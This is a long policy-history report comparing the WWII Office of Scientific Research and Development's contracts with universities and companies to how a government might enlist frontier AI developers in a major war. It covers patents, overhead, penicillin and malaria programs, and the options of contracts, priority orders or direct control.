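# Why the OSRD model of wartime research fits commercial AI developers poorly

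## The wartime research office and the case for copying it

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency that organized and paid for much of the United States' research on weapons and military medicine in the Second World War. It existed from June 1941 to the end of 1947. Universities, companies and hospitals did the research under contract, and the government covered their costs. Since about 2020, American legislators and writers on defense have held up the country's wartime effort as a model for artificial intelligence (AI), where the leading research again goes on outside government. The comparison raises the question of whether a government in a major war could enlist today's AI companies on the terms that brought in the universities of 1940.

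### Origins and structure

When Germany invaded France in May 1940, Vannevar Bush concluded that the United States was dangerously unprepared for a war it might soon have to fight. Bush was an electrical engineer and the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. He, MIT president Karl Compton, Harvard president James Conant, and Frank Jewett, who headed both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Labs, proposed a committee of civilian scientists to work on military problems. Bush took the plan to President Franklin Roosevelt on June 12. The document had six bullet points and Roosevelt approved it in ten minutes, according to Carnegie Science, the institution Bush then led. The committee, named the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), formally came into being on June 27.

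Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe a committee that began with eight members, no other staff and no precedent to follow. Its most consequential early decision was to adopt Bush's plan to contract research out to universities, research institutes and industrial laboratories. This let it use existing buildings, equipment and teams, and the scientists could stay with their employers. Conant had expected the government to build its own laboratories and staff them with scientists in uniform, as it had in the First World War. Contracting was radical at the time because, apart from agriculture, the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories. Earlier attempts to do so had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted to know how their money was spent.

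Within a year the NDRC had placed over 200 contracts, but it could only show that a device worked, and the military then had to develop and manufacture it. Its remit also excluded medicine, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle wounds in nearly every earlier war. Roosevelt created the OSRD by executive order on June 28, 1941 to fill these gaps, with Bush as director. The new agency took in the NDRC as its main branch, added a Committee on Medical Research, and could develop devices as well as research them. Congress now funded the work, instead of the president paying for it from his discretionary funds.

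Civilian scientists ran the OSRD at every level. At the NDRC, project ideas mostly came from specialist sections, where researchers met with officers who knew the problem in the field. The committee voted on proposals weekly, and Bush made the final decision. The National Academy of Sciences was itself a contractor. Its institutional history, *The Postwar Organization of Science* (National Academies Press), lists the features of the OSRD that had no precedent: the centralization of research in one office, the scale, the autonomy, the direct appropriations from Congress, and the method of contracting with universities and industry.

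### Money and results

The OSRD's budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the middle of 1946 it had spent over $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, according to Gross and Sampat) across more than 2,500 contracts. At its peak, a staff of about 1,500, of whom 850 were full-time and paid, directed the work of tens of thousands of scientists elsewhere. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent of research spending, including 23 percent for MIT and 17 percent for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), compared with 12.5 percent for the ten largest companies.

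Radar, which detects ships and aircraft by the radio waves they reflect, was the largest program. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT began work on it in November 1940, months before its contract was final, and by January was testing sets from the roofs of university buildings. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and supported research on over 100 radar systems. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar equipment. A team at Johns Hopkins University developed the proximity fuze, which used radar to set off an artillery shell at a fixed distance from its target, and Caltech worked on rockets.

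Penicillin belongs on the list with a qualification. The Committee on Medical Research focused its research on synthesizing the drug, but that program closed without success. The penicillin that reached the troops came from mold grown by drug companies. The committee had coaxed them into the work, which they funded themselves at first, and a separate agency, the War Production Board, helped them expand. Monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. The OSRD also ran the early research on uranium until the Army took over in 1943 to build the atomic bomb.

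Most historians consider the whole effort a success. But much of the detailed record comes from people who ran the office, and Gross and Sampat caution that these accounts may reflect the writers' own policy agendas. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (2011) argues that the same approach that let Bush mobilize so rapidly also led to the uncontrolled expansion of the partnership between science and government and the failure of civilian oversight, both of which later disappointed him.

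### AI developers and a great-power war

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Training requires a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centers and electric power, and it produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough compute can run the model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that these companies aim explicitly at systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to halt such development.)

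These are commercial firms with civilian customers, but a war between great powers would quickly make their work a military concern. Suppose China invaded Taiwan and the United States defended it. American commanders would want help finding weaknesses in enemy networks, sorting intelligence and moving supplies across the Pacific, and they would want to keep the best models out of Chinese hands. The fighting would also endanger the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so existing data centers would become harder to replace.

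Some of this has already begun in peacetime. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The article names military dependence as one of four triggers for tighter state control, alongside a dangerous jump in capability, officials losing sight of what the companies are doing, and a geopolitical shock. It argues that if cyber operations, targeting support or logistics come to depend on frontier models, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the developer.

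### Which wartime model?

Appeals to the 1940s in AI policy tend to name the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the atomic bomb. The Future of Defense Task Force (2020), a bipartisan group of eight members of the House Armed Services Committee, opened its recommendations by calling for the United States to win the AI race with that project as its model. The comparison conveys ambition, but the measures listed under it are much more modest purchasing rules. Every major weapons program would have to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it got funding, new programs would have to be ready for AI, and the Defense Department would gain more authority to try out mature technology. The task force also acknowledged that the private sector now invests more in research than the government does. It proposed tours of duty inside the Defense Department for technical staff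 from private companies, which comes close to the arrangement Bush had turned down.

*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) cited the task force as a sign of how widely people now apply the wartime research effort to new problems. A more recent example is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that President Trump's administration launched in November 2025. The executive order behind it calls the program "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." But the program builds on the government's own seventeen national laboratories, and its main task is not to persuade companies to lend their best people.

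Benson Pham's essay *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in Hamiltonian Journal, instead takes the War Production Board as its precedent. Business executives held leading positions on the board, the government financed plants and guaranteed purchases, and private firms kept control of operations. Pham proposes a federally chartered, industry-led consortium that would speed up power and grid connections, share compute and fund research that no single firm has reason to pay for. It could not build its own AI products. Such a consortium might help the companies grow, but it would not put their models or researchers to work on a military problem.

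The OSRD took on dozens of unsolved problems at once for several customers, and it relied on people who worked for other organizations. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had one goal and one customer, and the War Production Board oversaw the mass production of arms and supplies. Gross and Sampat argue that the OSRD is therefore the better precedent for crises that raise many research problems at once, and they apply it to the COVID-19 pandemic and, with more reservations, to climate change. AI in wartime would fit their description fairly well, since the armed forces would want many different things from it and the expertise sits in existing teams. But they also note that the private sector has a much larger role in both modern cases than it had in the OSRD's work, both as a customer for the results and in putting them into practice. Its role is at least as large in AI.

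### The argument and its hidden premise

Set out in steps, the case for copying the OSRD looks like this:

1. In 1940 the best researchers worked outside government, and contracts quickly brought them to military problems.
2. The best AI researchers also work outside government.
3. Contracts could therefore bring them to military problems quickly too.

The evidence for the historical step is strong. By October 1941, the research program had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, according to a count based on the directory *American Men of Science*. This was two months before Pearl Harbor, so wartime mood does not explain the figures. Contracts were not the only reason for this participation, though. Bush had influence with the president and an effectively unlimited budget, and many scientists already thought they would soon be needed.

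The trouble is that the word "outside" covers both a physics department and a company with paying customers, and the conclusion follows only if the two would respond to an offer in the same way. The argument depends on the unstated assumption that contractors have little to lose by agreeing. An organization that is free to refuse will accept a contract only if what it gains covers its costs plus whatever it gives up by taking the work, a requirement this report calls the participation condition. The OSRD offered "no gain, no loss," which meant that a contractor recovered its costs and earned no profit. Because the payment only offsets the costs, patriotism, reputation and the interest of the problem have to outweigh what the contractor gives up.

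For a university in 1940, the benefits of war work usually outweighed the drawbacks. The work disrupted teaching and ordinary research, and some universities were wary of bureaucratic control, but MIT did not sell radar sets, and no rival could take its customers while its physicists were busy. Government money also mattered more to universities then than it does to frontier AI developers now. The OSRD spent ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously spent on research, and few universities had a comparable offer from anyone else. A frontier AI developer can put the same engineers and chips to work for customers who pay more than cost. Pham cites OpenAI's projection that it would spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029, about twelve times the OSRD's entire outlay in 2022 dollars.

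The universities' readiness to sign is therefore poor evidence of how AI companies would respond. Even in the 1940s, several firms turned down the NDRC's first contracts over patent rights. An AI company might still agree, because its staff might feel the same urgency as the physicists did or the government might pay a commercial price.

### Three routes

If the assumption fails, a government at war still has other ways to get the work done. The three worth comparing differ mainly in how much say the company has.

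The OSRD used contract mobilization, in which the government enlists outside organizations through agreements they are free to refuse. The government may pay only their costs or a full commercial rate, and they can bargain over the conditions.

Under a priority order, a company must accept the government's order and fill it before those of its other customers, although it still gets paid and runs its own business. In the United States, the main authority for such orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defense orders first and direct the use of industrial resources.

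Under direct control, the government commands the company's decisions or assets. It may seize the company, take ownership of it, or leave its shareholders in place and issue binding instructions.

The Cairo Review places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum and expects Washington to move along it in stages. The government would first require reporting and testing, then require permission for certain uses, then claim priority access to the companies' capacity. It would take over companies only as a last resort or in response to a crisis. On that view, the most likely outcome is that the companies stay privately owned but the government can claim priority when it needs them. The prospect of an order or a seizure can also affect contracts. A company may sign mainly because it expects one or the other if it declines, and its agreement would then be weak evidence that the contract's terms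 were good enough on their own.

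## How a contract secured a university's research

Universities faced no threat of orders or seizure in 1940. The country was still at peace, and the NDRC could offer contracts but had no authority to make a university accept one. The reasons the universities signed so readily must therefore lie in the contracts themselves and in the universities' own circumstances.

### From the survey to the final report

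The committee first needed to know what each university could do. In the summer of 1940 Jewett wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities to ask about their laboratories and scientific staff. Conant then wrote to fifty institutions that had extensive facilities for advanced research, asking them to list only the fields in which they were exceptionally qualified. Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of the OSRD, reports that by early August Bush's aide Carroll Wilson had compiled the answers into a single volume, which was so useful that people in the office called it "the Bible."

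The committee leaned towards universities from the start. Its members expected industry to be busy soon with weapons production on an unprecedented scale, and they did not want to make heavy demands on company scientists as well. The Army and Navy supplied lists of the research they wanted, and the Army's first lists arrived a week before the committee formally existed.

A section of the NDRC then matched a military need to a laboratory. For example, at a meeting of the chemistry division on October 3, 1940, members heard that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in its aviators' breathing equipment. Linus Pauling, a chemist who had come from California for the meeting, thought about the problem for several days and designed a meter that used oxygen's response to a magnet, which distinguishes it sharply from other common gases. Caltech soon had a contract to develop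 the meter.

The section's proposal set out a plan of work, possible contractors, and the likely cost and duration. Gross and Sampat list four guidelines for choosing among contractors, the most important being the ability to get outstanding results quickly. This favored laboratories that needed few new people or facilities. If a device might go into production, the committee tried to avoid places where war work had already used up the labor supply. It also tried to spread contracts around where it could, and chose by lower price only when everything else was equal. Most proposals then went to the weekly vote and on to Bush, but a section with an urgent request could go straight to him and get approval immediately.

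On the medical side, by contrast, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and over thirty committees of medical researchers reviewed them and assigned letter grades. The Committee on Medical Research usually funded the projects the reviewers recommended.

After approval, the office could send a letter of intent, which let the contractor start work before signing a full contract. Contractors almost always started this way, weeks or months early, according to Irvin Stewart, the NDRC's executive secretary, who later wrote the office's administrative history. On August 29, 1940, the committee approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, which were willing to start at once. Work was well under way on campuses across the country by the start of the September term. At the University of Nebraska, for example, the chemist who had done the most important recent American work on certain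 arsenic compounds began preparing them for research on chemical warfare.

The contract required only that the university investigate a stated problem and give the committee a final report by a set date. The objective was general, and the researchers chose their own methods. In a December 1945 letter, which Larry Owens cites in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Bush argued that a research contract had to be this loose because neither side could know what the researchers would find, how they would find it or what it would cost. The government therefore could not write specifications, ask for competing bids or demand a performance bond, a guarantee that pays out if a contractor fails to deliver. The university earned its money by applying its skill to the problem and reporting the results, even if the problem remained unsolved.

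The office kept control mainly by keeping contracts short. They often ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend them if the work was going well. If it was going badly, the office could let the contract lapse without having to prove that the university had broken it. The Army, the Navy or both also assigned an officer to each project, so the researchers heard regularly from the people who would use their results.

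The research ended with the final report, but the paperwork could last much longer. In November 1947, more than two years after the war, the office had a staff of fourteen and 260 contracts it could not officially close because of patent matters.

### What "no gain, no loss" paid for

The office reimbursed salaries, equipment and supplies, the direct costs of the research, when the university submitted vouchers for them. It also paid overhead, meaning a share of indirect costs such as buildings and administration, which a university has to cover whether or not it takes on a particular project. The office initially set overhead for universities at 50 percent of labor costs; companies had a higher rate. On a contract with $40,000 in salaries and $20,000 in equipment and supplies, a university would have received $60,000 for direct costs and $20,000 for overhead.

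The 50 percent overhead rate was admittedly rough. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) dates the rule to 1942 and quotes Jewett's description of it at the time as "more or less arbitrary but seemingly equitable." There were no accepted standards for separating direct from indirect costs, and James Killian, later president of MIT, called the correct rate a "metaphysical concept." Some universities may have tried to inflate their overhead, and government auditors pushed back. The office eventually moved universities to a sliding scale, on which the rate fell as an institution took on more contracts. MIT kept the 50 percent rate for its smaller contracts but negotiated ceilings on its total overhead, and it settled the final amount only at the end of the war.

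A postwar review of the largest academic and industrial contractors found that about half had received too much overhead, 10 percent had received too little and 40 percent had broken even. Azoulay and colleagues put the overpaid share at 51 percent and add that these contractors had to refund the government. Stewart, who had helped run the system, concluded that it had left institutions "neither richer nor poorer" for their war work, and the refunds support his conclusion. But because the review combined universities with companies and its percentages count contractors rather than dollars, it does not show whether universities in particular gained from the original rate, or by how much.

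A contract could leave a university better off even if it only broke even on paper. A physics building cost about as much to maintain with war research going on inside it as without, so a payment towards its upkeep relieved the university's own budget. This mattered in 1940 because money was tight. The Harvard Crimson's *University Runs Into Red $58,605.15 Report Discloses* (1940) describes Harvard's first deficit in recent years, for the twelve months that ended three days after the NDRC was created. Harvard had cut its expenses by nearly $69,000, but its income had fallen by $128,000 as gifts, investment returns and tuition declined. The deficit was small, but even one of the country's richest universities had a use for a contract that helped pay for its existing buildings and administrators.

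The benefit of an OSRD contract depended on spare capacity. A laboratory already full of paid work had to turn some of it away to take the contract, and the overhead payment did not replace the lost income. The universities could accept these terms because they had few other buyers for their physicists' time.

### Why the universities agreed

Universities had no product sales to lose, and they soon had less teaching to do as well. Civilian enrollment fell as young men joined the forces, although Army and Navy trainees filled many of the empty dormitories and classrooms. With fewer students, a university could more easily put a professor on outside research, because there was less teaching for others to take over.

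Patriotism was important, but more so at some times than at others. The United States conscripted over ten million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. Conant thought people outdo themselves when those close to them face battle. This helps explain the long hours after 1941, but does less to explain why nineteen institutions started work in the summer of 1940, when most Americans knew the war in Europe only from the news.

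The way the office organized the work also made it easier for scientists and universities to agree. Most scientists liked the plan to leave them in their own laboratories, and so did university presidents who wanted to keep their staff together. A contract that set a general objective but prescribed no method greatly eased the fear of bureaucratic control.

OSRD could not leave all scientists where they were, as it had planned. The chemistry division tried for many months to avoid central laboratories, but as the work grew, it became harder to bring scattered chemists together or keep them informed of advances in related fields. It eventually built up large groups at several universities, including Illinois, Chicago and Northwestern. Radar and rocket research needed central laboratories from the beginning because the researchers had to have airfields and firing ranges. Thousands of scientists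 therefore had to move, but they went to other universities, where fellow academics ran the laboratories, and did not have to join the Army or the civil service.

Before the war, private foundations, donations and endowments provided almost all the money for university research, according to VoxEU. Time magazine put the prewar research budget of all American universities at about $30 million a year. *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* (Killian, 1982) counts over 800 OSRD contracts with nonprofit institutions, mainly universities, at a total cost of more than $330 million, equal to about eleven years of university research spending at the prewar rate.

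Money does less to explain why universities first signed than why they took on more and more work as the war went on. The NDRC's first-year contracts averaged only about $30,000 each, and nobody knew that the total would grow so large. Bush had suggested in June 1940 that the committee might spend $5 million in its first year, and some of those present thought this very high. Geiger writes that universities in general were slow to see the possibilities of federal research money, though atomic scientists were an exception.

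### The case of MIT

MIT received more OSRD money than any other university. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* puts its contracts at $106.8 million, more than three and a half times the $30 million that all American universities combined budgeted for research in a year before the war. Over the five years from late 1940, that was about $21 million a year. MIT's own prewar research budget was only part of the $30 million. Even if it had been as much as a tenth, the OSRD contracts would have provided seven times as much a year, which no customer or donor was going to match.

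Most of this money paid for the Radiation Laboratory, a national laboratory that MIT managed, so it was not ordinary income for MIT. The laboratory's director came from the University of Rochester and its associate director from the University of Illinois, and by 1945 the staff included people from 69 academic institutions. Only one MIT professor sat on its steering committee at the end of the war. MIT also passed some of the work on to other organizations, such as Bell Labs. MIT got the overhead payments, along with a reputation and a network of contacts that few rivals could equal. The laboratory closed after the war, but MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics and Lincoln Laboratory descended from it.

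MIT also took a financial risk that "no gain, no loss" did not strictly require. In July 1941 Congress was late in passing the annual appropriations, which put the laboratory's funding in doubt. The executive committee of MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee the salaries of key staff up to half a million dollars. When this looked insufficient, Compton went to John D. Rockefeller Jr., who personally guaranteed another half million. Congress soon provided the funds. MIT's leaders seem to have regarded the project as partly their own, since a contractor interested only in recovering its costs would have had good reason to stop work until the government could pay.

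MIT's readiness to sign is less surprising given that its president, Compton, also sat on the NDRC, which made the offer, and headed its division responsible for radar. Conant was in a similar position at Harvard, and Richard Tolman, another member of the committee, was a professor at Caltech. They had recruited many of the office's other scientists from people they knew. The radar specialists who voted to place the laboratory at MIT did have practical reasons, including its experienced microwave researchers, its ability to attract more academic scientists, and its closeness to the sea and an airport. But given these personal ties, MIT's readiness to sign is weak evidence of how an institution would respond to officials it did not know or trust.

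### Complaints about the system

The committee's leaders expected criticism for giving so much to so few, with reason. Ten states accounted for 90 percent of the spending on weapons research, and ten states also accounted for 90 percent of the spending on medical research. The leaders argued that building up weaker departments would have taken time, and they wanted results from the laboratories that could deliver them soonest. That was a reasonable defense of the decisions made in 1940 and 1941, but those decisions still affected the universities left out. Scores of institutions released scientists to work elsewhere and then had to search the country for replacements, which Baxter calls a real sacrifice.

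Owens blames the later loss of civilian oversight on the office's division of labor, in which Bush centralized the management of research in Washington and left private contractors to carry it out. He traces this method to "associationalism," the idea, influential in the 1920s, that government should coordinate private organizations instead of building a large bureaucracy of its own. By the beginning of 1946, about a quarter of the office's end-of-war program had passed to the armed forces, and roughly two-thirds of that quarter went to the Navy. Bush had wanted a single program of weapons research, and he warned in December 1945 that "an uncoordinated scramble between services" would be a catastrophe.

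Owens accepts that the contracts worked quickly, and his argument is about what they led to. It therefore leaves the case for using contracts to get research started largely intact, but it is a serious objection to judging them by speed alone. An office that relies on outside institutions to do the work gains little lasting power over them, and it has even less once another agency offers them money.

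After the war, Time reported that the Army and Navy were prepared to spend $135 million to $175 million on research, much of it in universities. The old total from all sources had been $30 million. The Navy acknowledged contracts of $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago, among others. Many scientists feared that the armed forces were taking over American science and would steer the best researchers towards military ends.

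Killian remembered the same period much more favorably. He points out that most secret projects on campus closed soon after the war and that practically all universities then banned secret work. The Navy's research office funded basic science generously and, in his view, respected academic freedom. Killian had led a university that benefited greatly from this funding, so he was not a neutral witness, although the closures are a matter of record. His account addresses the fear of military control better than the fear of dependence, because a physicist could be free to choose a topic and still have no other source of money on the same scale.

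### How much the universities had at stake

Universities gave up staff, and the scientists who stayed often had to leave their own fields. Werner Bachmann, a chemist at the University of Michigan, recalled that his heart sank when Conant and a colleague asked him to work on explosives. Within a year he had developed a process that saved the government over $100 million. Universities also had to accept armed guards, background checks and a rule that researchers could see only the secret information they needed for their own work, a considerable burden for institutions that existed to publish and teach.

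Universities also competed with one another, though not for customers. A university that lent its physicists to MIT was strengthening a rival, and it could not be sure of getting them back. Owens notes that some schools sought federal support much less aggressively than MIT, which had begun to explore such arrangements before the war. If a university cared about its standing relative to MIT or Caltech, a contract that only covered its costs could still be worth having, and staying out could weaken its position.

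Unlike a company's losses, most of a university's were temporary. Teaching and open research could resume when the war ended, and most of the scientists returned to them. The universities had not lost a product line to a competitor in the meantime. The standard contract for the large university laboratories gave the government the first claim on any patents, which caused little controversy at the time, but companies that expected to sell their inventions saw the same terms very differently.

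## How the office dealt with companies that had their own markets

Radio makers, chemical companies and drug manufacturers also did research for the OSRD. Many of them already sold products close to what the armed forces wanted, so they had a commercial stake in the work. These companies are a better guide than MIT to how AI developers might behave. Several refused the patent terms that universities accepted, and drug companies did some of their most valuable work without money from the office.

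### The companies' share of the work

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, compiled the records of 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 contractors, worth $462 million. The ten companies that received the most got $57.8 million between them, or 12.5 percent of the total. The top ten universities got $284 million, and MIT alone received almost twice as much as the ten companies combined. Western Electric, which made equipment for the telephone company AT&T, led the companies with $15.2 million, followed by General Electric with $7.6 million, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) with $6.0 million and DuPont with $5.4 million. The other six were Monsanto, Eastman Kodak, Zenith, Westinghouse, Remington Rand and Sylvania.

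The remaining 26 percent went to 441 smaller contractors, some of them companies. Even if companies had received all of it, their total share would have been 38.5 percent, well below the ten universities' share. Most of the OSRD's money therefore went to institutions with no products to sell, and the usual picture of the office is right to that extent.

The companies probably contributed more than the spending suggests, however. Engineers from AT&T and CBS joined the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which worked on jamming enemy radar, and did their work under a university contract. The office's patents also suggest that industry played a larger role. Massachusetts and California, which had the largest university laboratories, received 53 percent of the contract money and produced 30 percent of the patents. New York and New Jersey, which had many industrial laboratories, received less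 than 23 percent of the money and produced 37 percent of the patents. Patents are a rough measure, since companies had more reason than universities to file them, but the gap is large.

Research was also a small part of what companies could earn from the war. After Pearl Harbor the office surveyed industrial plants for the stage between laboratory trials and mass production, thinking that a company that developed a device might go on to manufacture it. The armed forces spent over $3 billion on radar, more than fifty times the combined value of the ten largest companies' research contracts. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse were among the radar manufacturers. A company could more easily accept a research contract without profit if it expected a production order to follow.

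Western Electric, the largest company contractor, was also well connected. AT&T owned it, and Jewett, an AT&T vice president, sat on the NDRC. As with Compton and MIT, this makes Western Electric's participation weak evidence of how a company without such ties would respond.

### What the companies refused

The NDRC's first contracts gave the committee sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. The committee reasoned that the public should own research it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign. Stewart, whom Gross and Sampat quote at length, attributed this to burdens that a university did not have. The committee wanted companies to lend it their best researchers, at cost, for projects that the committee chose. These projects were often close to the companies' regular business, and the companies had often spent years and large sums of their own money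 building the necessary expertise.

Suppose a radio manufacturer had spent ten years developing a vacuum tube, and the NDRC then paid for six months of work to adapt it for radar. The government's contribution might be minor, but the NDRC could claim the resulting patent. It could then license the manufacturer's competitors to make the improved tube while refusing the manufacturer a license. The NDRC's payment for six months of salaries and overhead would be far less than the manufacturer's loss.

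After long negotiations, the committee gave way on most of this. Under the revised clause, the contractor had the first right to patent its inventions, and the government received a permanent, royalty-free license to make and use them for military purposes. The radio manufacturer could therefore keep competitors out of the civilian market for the improved tube, but it could not charge the Navy a royalty. The committee had wanted a license covering all government uses but did not get one.

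Companies had got the office to change its standard clause. The overwhelming majority of industrial contractors received the new one, while the large university laboratories worked under a version of the old one. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes the office's contract language as "standardized but negotiable."

Stewart had some reason to present the companies' case sympathetically. Senator Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat, had criticized the office for letting contractors turn publicly funded research into private property, and for giving so much of the work to big business and a few universities. Bush argued in defense that companies would not take part unless they could keep their patents, and that the military license was enough for the war. The refusals support his first point, but we can't tell from them how many companies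 would have held out if the committee had stood firm, especially once the country was at war.

The uranium program suggests that the companies' bargaining power had limits. Its early contracts also left patents with the contractors. When it became clear that the research might lead to a bomb, Roosevelt told Bush to arrange for the government to own them. All the contractors agreed, including Standard Oil's development company, which held nearly $1 million in uranium contracts. The change effectively applied to work the contractors had already done. It probably helped that nobody had an established civilian uranium business to protect, and that the request came from the president.

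The office also paid companies more overhead than it paid universities, initially 100 percent of labor costs rather than 50 percent. At those rates, a company would have received $20,000 more than a university on a contract with $40,000 in salaries. The office later reimbursed a company's actual indirect costs if its accounts could identify the OSRD's share. The higher rate is weaker evidence of bargaining power than the patent clause, because companies may have had higher indirect costs. Neither rate compensated for other work that the researchers had to put aside.

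The arguments continued after the clause was revised. Larry Owens suggests in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* that the office's most serious patent dispute may have been with Raytheon. He also found correspondence about patents with General Motors, and difficulties with DuPont over a project on the explosive RDX. But Owens cites the historian R. J. Overy's view that the United States and Britain mobilized industry more successfully than the other warring countries because they brought civilian managers into weapons research in a way that respected commercial self-interest. If Overy is right, concessions to companies helped the American system work.

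### Penicillin on the companies' own money

Drug companies could expect a clearer civilian market than most contractors, but they still hesitated to work on penicillin. Howard Florey's laboratory at Oxford had purified the drug but could not make enough of it for human trials, and British companies could not help during the war. Florey came to the United States in 1941. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which had experience growing mold, began looking for ways to increase the yield. A. N. Richards, the chairman of the Committee on Medical Research, promised Florey he would do everything possible to speed up production.

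In late 1941 the committee brought Bush and the Peoria laboratory together with Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. Most of the companies were reluctant. Merck and Pfizer worried that penicillin would contaminate their other products, and they wanted more proof from Peoria before going ahead. The committee was not offering to pay for their production work, so it tried to make that work easier and less risky. It sent them progress reports from Peoria and passed information between them. It also helped them get waivers from antitrust scrutiny, found academics to evaluate their samples, and worked with the War Production Board, which could prioritize their orders for scarce equipment.

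The companies agreed to pay for their own work on penicillin. Gross and Sampat mention patriotism and reputation among their motives. The prospect of patents was a weak motive, because penicillin was already a known substance and a company could hope to patent only a way of making it. By 1942 the companies were producing 40 million units a month, enough to treat about forty patients. They let the committee organize all the testing and at first gave it the drug for free.

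Supplying the armed forces required much larger plants. The War Production Board contacted 175 potential producers and eventually included 20 in the program. Private companies paid about $22 million of the $30 million spent on plants, or nearly 75 percent. Their share was roughly eight times the value of all the OSRD's penicillin contracts, which came to $2.8 million and went mostly to hospitals and universities.

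Companies also stood to gain from the $22 million they spent. The government let them write off the plants against tax faster than usual, and as the main wartime buyer it paid prices that covered their costs plus a margin. The plants could also supply civilian patients later. Basil Achilladelis, whose study of the industry Gross and Sampat cite, calls antibiotics the major market for pharmaceuticals over the following 25 years and credits the wartime program with giving American companies their start.

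In 1942, though, no company could count on this. The Committee on Medical Research was also trying to synthesize penicillin, and success might have made a plant for growing mold worthless. This possibility reportedly slowed investment. The companies bore most of the risk themselves, whereas the US government took on much of the equivalent risk for COVID-19 vaccines.

The companies working on synthesis had a different arrangement. The committee chose nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Several of the leading companies had already started their own research, so the committee offered them token contracts without funding. A company could patent its results if Bush approved, but it had to license them to the government and the other contractors at reasonable royalties. It also had to submit monthly reports, which the committee could share with the company's rivals,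 and Bush could inspect its work and records.

These were demanding terms for a contract that paid nothing. In return, a company got information from the other participants and protection from antitrust enforcement while they worked together. This was valuable to a company that meant to do the research anyway and feared that a rival would succeed first. The synthesis program showed that companies with competing interests would open their laboratories to the government without being paid if they expected to learn enough from one another. Because the program failed, it does not show that the arrangement was a good way to produce a drug.

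### Malaria drugs without contracts

Many companies that helped with malaria research did not sign a contract. When Japan seized Java in 1942, it cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. A substitute called atabrine was available, but soldiers were reluctant to take it because of side effects such as discolored skin and stomach trouble. The Committee on Medical Research funded further work on atabrine and began testing thousands of other compounds to find a better drug.

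Companies owned many of the compounds that the wartime malaria program wanted to test. A compound that failed against malaria might still be useful for something else, and a company that revealed what it had made could lose its lead over competitors. The program therefore created categories of information that allowed companies to submit compounds in confidence. William Mansfield Clark, who led the program, was determined to protect the companies' interests, and he argued throughout the war with Bush and Richards, who wanted wider disclosure.

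The historian Leo Slater, cited by Gross and Sampat, suggests that patent terms may have discouraged companies from signing contracts. Medical contracts, like university contracts, normally gave the government first claim to any patents. A company without a contract kept its patents and could still take part. The program's final survey covered compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions. The committee supported research or testing of over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The 78 formal contracts, worth $4.8 million, went largely to universities. Allied Chemical & Dye, with about $250,000, was the only company among the five largest contractors.

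The new compounds made little difference to the war. Chloroquine, which later became a revolutionary treatment, arrived too late. The troops used atabrine, once research had established in 1943 that it was safe and effective and General Douglas MacArthur had in effect ordered them to take it. The companies also gave up fairly little by cooperating. A company that submitted an existing compound for testing could keep its researchers and the products it was already selling, and it might learn something useful about the compound.

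### How far an AI developer resembles these companies

Gross and Sampat conclude from the OSRD's programs that a government should be more willing to leave patents with a contractor that already has relevant assets, has valuable other uses for its staff, or pays for much of the work itself. A frontier AI developer fits this description much better than a university. It has trained its models at its own expense, and it has customers who will pay for its researchers' time and its chips. It would therefore have good reason to demand something like the revised patent clause, under which the government could use a model for military purposes while the company kept the weights and the right to sell any improvements.

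An AI developer would also fear helping a competitor, as the 1940s companies did. If it showed officials how it trains its models, they might pass the methods on to another developer, deliberately or by accident. The malaria program offers a partial solution. A developer could let military researchers test a model on the company's computers without revealing its weights or training methods. It might do this for free, since the researchers could find flaws that its staff had missed.

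The comparison is weaker because the government might need much more of an AI company. Western Electric, the OSRD's largest industrial contractor, had contracts worth about $3 million a year over five years. Private investment in penicillin plants averaged about $1 million per company. A manufacturer could lend the OSRD a research team and carry on with the rest of its business, and many had less ordinary business to lose because of wartime limits on civilian production. In a major war, the government might want an AI developer's best model and a large part of its compute, which the company also needs to serve its customers and train its next model. The closest parallel is probably Merck and Pfizer's fear of contamination, because their war work threatened the products that kept them in business.

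Companies that signed with the OSRD also gave up control over how the military used their inventions. The OSRD's license was permanent and covered all military purposes, so a radio manufacturer could not later object to a particular use. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can set conditions on its use and cut off access if the government breaks them, so it might expect to keep some control.

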